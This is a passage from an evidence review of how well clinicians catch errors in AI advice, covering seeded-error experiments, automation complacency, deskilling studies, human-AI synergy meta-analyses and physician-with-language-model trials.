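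The loss of 7% is small compared with the mammogram results, but the gain of 3% is small too. Neither good nor bad advice has much effect on people who mostly keep their own answers. A hospital that bought AI to improve on a baseline of 63% would probably be disappointed with 65%.

Both groups of clinicians who resisted wrong advice had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. That may well have helped them, but they were also specialists working on familiar problems, and in London the wrong doses were extreme. These experiments can't separate the effect of answering first from the effects of these other factors.

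*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found much less resistance to incorrect advice. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. A hospital that asked these clinicians how much they trusted each recommendation could have concluded that they had noticed the errors.

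### The designs compared

| Experiment | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Unaided baseline | With wrong advice | With correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosing six written cases | Half in one group, none in the other | None | 14.0 points lower than the error-free group, averaged over all six cases | 84.9% in the error-free group |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating 40 mammograms | 30% | None | 20% to 46% right, depending on experience | 80% to 82% right |
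| Jabbour and colleagues, as Healthcare Dive reports | Finding the cause of respiratory failure | Six AI cases, from standard and biased models | 73% right | Down 11.3 points (biased model) | Up 2.9 points (standard model) |
| British eye-tracking study, as AuntMinnie reports | Finding cancers the AI had missed | Higher than in normal screening | 71% found | 39% found | Not applicable to these cases |
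| Festor and colleagues | Choosing doses for simulated sepsis patients | 33% | Doctors' own first doses, not scored as right or wrong | 83% stopped | 29% stopped |
| Küper and colleagues, in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Making 24 skin classifications | Under about a third, inferred from the overall gain | 63% right | Down 7% | Up 3% |

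Qazi and colleagues and Dratsch and colleagues compare wrong advice with right advice, so their gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from right advice. An unaided baseline makes it possible to separate the two. In the Jabbour experiment, the gap between the standard and the biased model is 14.2 points, of which 11.3 are harm from the biased model and 2.9 are the lost benefit of the standard one. The 14.0 points from Pakistan and the 11.3 points from the United States are therefore not comparable, and the studies also used different scoring.

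Wrong advice changed what clinicians did in all four rows that report the effects of both wrong and correct advice on the same clinicians. But the size of the change reflects the task as much as the clinicians. A doctor who has just worked out a sensible dose can easily spot an extreme one, while a BI-RADS category that is one step too high is harder to recognize as wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent. A trusted but mistaken colleague might therefore also cause some of the harm shown in the table. A hospital still has reason to worry more about the software, because one system can give the same wrong advice to every doctor there.

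*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, notes that no comparable experiment has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. Sonographers interpret images while moving the probe, so a wrong suggestion could affect which images they capture. Results from experiments with finished mammograms may therefore not apply to live scanning.

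### What carries over to practice

Seeded errors were much more common in these experiments than errors should be in a system that a hospital has chosen to use. This exaggerates the average harm. In the Pakistani trial's error group, half of the advice was wrong. If each faulty recommendation causes a 28-point loss, the average loss is 14 points at that error rate, but only 1.4 points if 5% of recommendations are faulty. However, frequent errors may also make clinicians more wary, so they could be more likely to accept any particular error in practice than in the experiments, even though the total harm is lower.

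The lack of consequences in experiments probably raises acceptance of wrong advice, because some participants will have read less carefully than they would at work. But they also knew that researchers would grade their answers, and people tend to try harder when someone is watching. Nobody grades a doctor's agreement with a risk score on a busy ward. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Written cases also remove some ways of catching errors, such as repeating an examination or waiting for a test. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of 2026 experiments with physicians, lists the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease among the information that simplified tasks leave out. These omissions should make experiments overstate how many errors get through. The overstatement may be small, though, because the London doctors had a patient mannequin, a monitor and a chart in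 front of them and did not go back to check them more often after an unsafe recommendation. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of diagnostic advice from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks.

Experiments that give clinicians plenty of time, by contrast, are likely to understate how often they accept errors under normal conditions. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the researchers in London allowed about seven, far longer than a radiologist usually gets for a screening mammogram. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, found that they depended significantly more on AI advice when time was short.

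Participants' beliefs about the system also matter, and researchers handle them differently. The London doctors knew that their system was not fully tested, which probably made them more sceptical than staff using a product their hospital has approved. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* were not told whether the AI had been validated, and according to the paper they probably assumed it had. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with ten correct suggestions. A radiologist using a reliable product would see far more than that in a month, so this part of the design may be less artificial than it looks.

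The choice of errors could skew the results either way. Extreme doses are easier to catch than most mistakes a real system makes, but plausible errors designed to mislead may be harder. Real systems also make many trivial errors that reviewers can overlook without harming anyone, and a researcher who can include only three or four errors is unlikely to choose trivial ones.

Clinicians who use the same tool for months might learn where it fails, which they can't do in a session of an hour or so. But they need to find out that the advice was wrong, and often nobody tells them. Seeing the evidence may not be enough either, since the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* struggled to learn from results that contradicted the AI's suggestions.

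Limited evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a language model's assessments. A classifier did hardly better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the AI's help from the notes of those who didn't. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

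These doctors evidently didn't copy everything the AI wrote. But the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many of the AI's own errors the doctors accepted, and a few accepted errors among many ordinary notes would be hard for a classifier to detect. The notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the AI altogether. A direct test would need wrong advice about real patients, and researchers can hardly plant dangerous advice without a second check to stop it from reaching the patient.

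## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before hospitals had AI, and much of the evidence on missed errors comes from flight simulators and picture-search tasks. There is less clinical evidence, and for some explanations it is indirect.

### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

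The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and a share that switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the switching one. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

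Competing work seems to be one reason reviewers miss errors. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to people with several tasks shifting attention away from the one the machine appears to be handling. They conclude that this happens to experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Very few clinicians have monitoring as their only task. A physician checking drafted messages also has patients to see, and the software usually behaves much the same from one day to the next, like the constant routine. The 20-minute figure applies to that simulation, though, and is not a safe limit for an inbox session.

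*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two medical experiments. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel) when AI was marking polyps. In the other, readers of mammograms detected significantly less when they expected computer support.

### Declining vigilance

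Attention can also fade during a long task. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. AHRQ applies the same idea to AI, warning that clinicians whose software rarely makes errors may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

Reviewing a finished document or image, however, differs from the task in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appear only briefly, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist whose attention lapses for a moment can therefore look again.

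The vigilance experiments probably apply better to human-on-the-loop oversight, such as a nurse watching a dashboard for warnings, or to colonoscopy, where the camera moves past a polyp. With a mammogram or a drafted message, the greater danger may be that the reviewer moves on too soon.

### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered pictures. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

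Researchers disagree about the reason. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that when they can correct a hasty answer, many of the misses disappear. This is encouraging, since a clinician can usually reopen an image or reread a draft before signing it.

But the effect also appears in hospitals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer.

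Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in a separate, later session. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the radiologists in the later session presumably knew it was a study and may have tried harder.

Some types of target can be far rarer than the average. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. About 0.5% of mammography exams show cancer, and fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it.

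AI errors divide into types in the same way. If 1% of drafts contain an error and a tenth of those errors are wrong doses, a physician will see a wrong dose about once in 1,000 drafts. It is less certain that reviewers miss rare AI errors as often as people miss rare objects, because in these experiments people searched pictures rather than checked text. Rarity also can't explain why physicians missed most of the errors in the Biro experiment, where faulty drafts were common.

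### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring means that a person's final judgment stays too close to the first answer they encounter. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a numbered wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them to estimate the share of United Nations members that were African countries. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates.

An AI system's suggestion is much more informative than a number spun on a wheel, so a clinician is often right to shift their judgement towards it. Anchoring does harm when the suggestion is wrong and the clinician gives too little weight to evidence against it.

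AHRQ describes two related habits. Functional fixedness makes it hard to think beyond the most obvious solution, so a plausible AI suggestion may keep a clinician from considering less common diagnoses. Confirmation bias leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe, so they may examine an output less closely if it matches what they already suspect. Both could have played a part when most physicians in the Biro experiment missed the child's diabetic ketoacidosis. Its symptoms overlap with those of a stomach bug, and the draft had already offered that less serious explanation.

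The clinical experiments are consistent with anchoring but don't isolate it. Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice mostly resisted bad suggestions, but their tasks also differed from those of the clinicians who saw the advice first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes poor reliance as including anchoring on AI output, but presents this as a conceptual framework, not an observed type of clinician.

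### Time pressure, false alarms and ignored advice

According to AHRQ, people rely too much on automation particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. AHRQ also points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental effort, and clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing less carefully. A physician who checked every fact in a draft reply against the chart could easily take longer than if they had written the reply themselves.

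A large number of alerts can have the opposite effect, called under-reliance, in which clinicians reject correct advice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. If there are four, an AI system that marks 90% of exams with cancer and 5% of those without would mark about 53 exams per 1,000, and about 50 of those would be from women without cancer.

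The system will then mark about 3.6 exams with cancer and 50 without, so only about one marked exam in 15 has cancer. A radiologist who dismisses a mark will usually be right. Of the roughly 947 exams without a mark, only about one in 2,400 has cancer, so accepting an unmarked exam as clear is nearly always right too. The same radiologist can therefore rely on the AI too little when it marks something and too much when it doesn't. Both habits usually lead to the right decision, but each occasionally causes the radiologist to miss a cancer.

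Under-reliance may also help explain why experienced doctors sometimes gain nothing from AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who used AI to find polyps. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI and in 39.5% with it. The rate for the six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a significant change.

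Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software and so used it less effectively, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. They also mention that some doctors find the sound signal disturbing and that false markings can be exhausting. But the researchers did not count how many correct markings the doctors ignored. The experienced doctors may already have been finding most of these polyps without the software.

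### Why two checks don't simply multiply

A common argument for human review is that a person and a machine are unlikely to miss the same thing. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives an example about hazards in scientific laboratories. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 30%, both miss only 6% (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). Even if the researcher is tired and misses half of the hazards, both would miss only 15%.

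This multiplication works only if the misses are independent, meaning that the researcher is no more likely to miss a hazard when the AI has missed it too. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

The AI misses 30 out of 100 hazards. The important number is how many of those 30 the person finds, which can't be determined from the person's average over all 100. The table is calculated on the assumption that the person always acts on a correct warning.

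| Person's miss rate on the 30 hazards the AI missed | Hazards that escape both | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | Independent misses |
| 61% | About 18 | Slightly better than the person alone |
| 67% | 20 | The same as the person alone |
| 100% | 30 | The same as the AI alone |

The 61% comes from the small British eye-tracking study, in which readers using AI missed that share of the cancers the AI hadn't marked. The study concerned mammograms, not laboratory hazards, so the second row is only an illustration. It shows that such a high miss rate would remove nearly all the benefit of the second check.

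A person's misses and an AI's may not be independent even if the person never sees the AI's answer, because some targets are hard for everyone. A radiologist and an algorithm may both miss a tumour because it is faint. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* tested a similar effect by showing people the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%). In Radpour's example, shared difficulty alone could raise the rate at which both miss a hazard from 6% to as much as 20%, if the AI also missed every hazard the person missed.

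A person who sees the AI's answer first may search less carefully where the AI has found nothing, which is another reason the two may miss the same things. Their joint miss rate can then rise above 20%, which is worse than the person working alone.

Radpour acknowledges that errors are most dangerous when they become correlated, for example because people defer uncritically to wrong outputs. He argues that errors stay largely uncorrelated when AI acts as an adviser or auditor. That is plausible if the AI checks work a person has already done. In most clinical review the person checks the AI instead, so his argument supports human-in-the-loop requirements less than the 6% suggests.

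### Does a more accurate AI make its errors harder to catch?

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as a clinical AI system improves. A better system makes errors rarer, and rare targets are easier to miss. Reviewers also have more reason to trust it, and AHRQ notes that people monitor highly reliable systems especially poorly. The remaining errors may be subtler if developers have already removed the obvious ones.

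Careful checking also finds errors less often when fewer drafts contain them. Suppose a full check of a draft takes an extra 90 seconds and always catches any error. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a physician spends an average of 30 extra minutes checking for each error found. If 1% are wrong, that rises to two and a half hours. A busy physician could reasonably decide to spend that time on something else.

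The direct evidence is weaker. In the 1993 flight simulation, people did worse when reliability was constant than when it varied, but this doesn't show that they did worse because reliability was high. The search experiments varied how rare the targets were, but their participants weren't checking a machine. The obvious test would be to give clinicians the same errors from a more accurate and a less accurate system, but none of the seeded-error experiments in the previous section did this.

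Harder to catch also doesn't mean more harm overall. Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates show this when applied to 1,000 searches:

| Searches with a target | Miss rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

When targets become fifty times rarer, people are about four times as likely to miss each one, so they miss far fewer in total. If AI errors follow a similar pattern, an upgrade that makes errors five times rarer will reduce the number reaching patients unless reviewers also become at least five times as likely to miss each one. That can't happen if reviewers already miss a third of the errors, because their miss rate can at most triple.

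A better AI system is therefore likely to make patients safer even as its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. A hospital that keeps using the catch rate measured on the old version may then overestimate how much review adds.

### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

A reviewer also needs the skill to find what the AI missed, and long-term reliance on AI might erode that skill. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied colonoscopy at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, doctors worked with or without AI depending on the date of the examination.

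Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

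| Period | AI used? | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with a drop at all four centres. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. But the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063).

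The trial randomised the use of AI after its introduction, but it did not randomise patients between the periods before and after. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex couldn't correct.

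In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload might have lowered detection by tiring doctors or leaving them too little time. He doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped test the workload explanation.

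The third row of the table is another reason for caution. Doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but if AI helps, the rate should have gone up. Something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection in the second period whether or not doctors used AI. Deskilling could also explain the lower rate, if doctors had become worse at searching and the software made up for only part of the loss.

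In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but call it skill reallocation. They suggest that doctors with a reliable tool may spend less attention on searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a polyp. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

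The Norwegian study provides a partial follow-up. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. After adjustment, the change was not significant in either group, so the doctors neither lost skill nor kept the improvement they had made with AI.

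For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A small lasting decline is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely. However, the two studies used different AI systems and measures of detection, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary decline would still matter to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would be reviewing the AI's output while the decline lasted.

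Two other studies found no sign of lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. Over three years, however, ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists.

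## Do clinicians with AI do better than either alone?

Clinicians with AI can do better than clinicians alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines human augmentation as a person with AI outperforming a person alone, and synergy as the combination outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. A legislature deciding whether to require review needs to know how the AI does alone, and a finding of augmentation doesn't show that.

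### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies that scored performance differently, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

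The second comparison is a little unfair to the combination. Researchers use the same noisy results to decide whether the clinicians or the AI did better alone and to set the benchmark, and picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to set the benchmark slightly too high. A hospital would also have to know in advance which of the two to pick.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a test of the AI alone, so the second average is based on far fewer results than the first.

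AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some of the extracted numbers are probably wrong. But the 2024 analysis gave similar results from an almost entirely different set of studies, so extraction errors are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

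In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. The confidence intervals describe the average experiment, so a hospital can't use them to predict how its own tool will perform. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), although this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Diagnosis is more like choosing between options, and drafting a reply to a patient is more like creating something, so review may add more to drafts than to diagnoses. The evidence for that is thin, because only 34 results came from creation tasks.

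Pooled evidence on clinicians and language models is newer and less certain. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a test of AI second opinions, cites 2026 meta-analyses, including one by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The gain varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the risk of bias was substantial. *From model failure to system harm* describes a 2026 meta-analysis that found possible benefits for some tasks and a lot of uncertainty. These gains are augmentation, meaning improvement over clinicians alone, so they don't show what clinicians add to the AI.

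### When the person lowers the score

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in clinical review.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which kept the screen design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

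| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. One can estimate how well they have to do this. Assume that the final answer is right whenever the person and the AI are both right, and wrong whenever both are wrong. In the remaining cases only one of them is right, and the person has to choose:

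combined accuracy = b + d × q

Here b is the share of cases where both are right, d is the share where exactly one is right, and q is how often the person sides with the right one.

If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, both are right on about 40% of the hotel reviews and exactly one is right on about 48%. The combined accuracy of 69% then means that people chose the right answer in about 60% of these split cases, less than the 69% they would have got by always following the AI. With the birds, people chose the right answer in about 86% of the split cases, compared with the 61% they would have got by always trusting themselves.

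Mistakes are rarely independent, so these figures are only rough. The formula also confirms that a better AI can make review counterproductive. For example, a clinician might be right 90% of the time alone and pick the right answer in 80% of cases where the two disagree. That clinician's review would raise accuracy from 95% to 96.7% with one AI, but lower it from 99% to 97.7% with a better one.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes the pessimistic reading of the 2024 analysis. It reanalyses all 74 papers and finds that most experimenters never told participants whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of higher synergy in the studies that did. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with positive synergy when participants also got feedback, and negative synergy when they didn't. The studies differed in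 other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. Even if it is, clinicians seldom find out which AI outputs were wrong, so most clinical review probably resembles the experiments without feedback.

Some medical authors are more optimistic. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* asserts that growing evidence shows clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone. This can be true even if the average effect is negative, since the combination did outperform both on the bird images. But the paper summarises one of its supporting studies, on AI-drafted chest X-ray reports, as finding faster reporting and better sensitivity, neither of which shows that the radiologists improved on the AI.

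### Physicians with language models

The best-known medical example of AI alone outperforming clinicians with AI is a study from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning in much the same way as in the Pakistani trial.

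Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without AI (2 to 30).

The result for GPT-4 alone came from a secondary analysis, in which the researchers ran the six cases through the model three times. They had refined their prompt beforehand, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a tool once or never. Many physicians may therefore never have seen the answers that scored 92%. Weak prompts, as well as rejected advice, could explain the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of review. Goh and colleagues also warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had already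 selected and summarised the information in each case.

A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested physicians' decisions about what to do for the patient. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 physicians worked on five cases and scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians with GPT-4 still did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

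A trial with a newer model largely removes the problem of prompting. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 physicians, mostly in France and three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Each physician worked on up to ten complex kidney cases and named the three most likely diagnoses for each. Physicians in the AI group listed their diagnoses, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had written in advance and could revise their list.

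Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone listed it in 77.1%. If we treat the trial as a test of review, the physicians raised the error rate from GPT-5's 22.9% to 42.5%.

The physicians in the AI group seldom adopted wrong suggestions, but they often rejected right ones. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and they corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 first answers that were right became wrong after a wrong suggestion. These 69 seem to be all the right first answers in the AI group, so GPT-5 made at most 247 correct suggestions (178 + 69), and the final answer was wrong in at least 38% of those cases. This is in effect a very high harmful override rate, even though the physicians were only keeping their own answers.

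Similarly, the one answer in 69 doesn't show how often wrong advice misled physicians who had been right, because many of the 69 answers will have come with correct advice.

The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. This may be chance, or physicians may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming. Either way, the final difference of about 20 points between the groups is a better estimate of what the AI added than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

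Bentegeac and colleagues compare their results with a trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, which tested two ways for physicians and AI to work together. The three trials that report all the scores rank them in the same order:

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
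| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In Goh's trial, access to AI closed about a tenth of the gap between the physicians and the AI. In the two later trials, it closed about half the gap or slightly more. Physicians seem to be getting more out of AI advice than in 2023, but the trials differ in too many ways to show whether the cause is better models, more practice or better ways of presenting the advice.

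Other recent results are mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians in simulated consultations listed a correct diagnosis 75% of the time with AI and 65% without it. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with standard advice from a language model, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8).

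*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributes this to automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's output too little weight. The kidney trial fits this explanation. The seeded-error experiments mostly show clinicians trusting AI too much, but trusting it too little can do just as much damage to the result if the AI is usually right.

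### How good is the AI with real patients?

Written cases probably make AI look better than it would be on a ward, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and left out most of the irrelevant details. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, reviewed 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The models outperformed humans in 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Some of the models are presumably out of date, so the share may be higher for current ones.

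If clinicians outperform AI in much of real care, the pooled results suggest that the two together should do better than either alone, which would make review worthwhile. The trials on written cases can't rule this out.

It is also hard to tell from a live consultation how well the AI would do alone. The adjudicators of the simulated consultations graded both the AI's diagnoses and the physicians'. But the AI worked from the patient's answers to the physician's questions, so its score depended partly on the physician.

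### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest favourable evidence from real care comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, software gave each exam in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them.

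The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports on an analysis of 53,043 women screened with AI support and 52,872 screened with standard double reading, all enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. That workload reduction implies that nearly nine in ten exams had only one reader.

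A screening programme can find more cancers without helping patients if the extra ones would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore compared interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A more careful reader of the mammograms might have caught some of them.

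The trial recorded 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026), or about 82 women and 93 women. It met its goal of showing that AI support was not worse by more than a preset margin. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study was too small to show superiority.

epocrates reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 73.8% with standard reading and significantly higher with AI.

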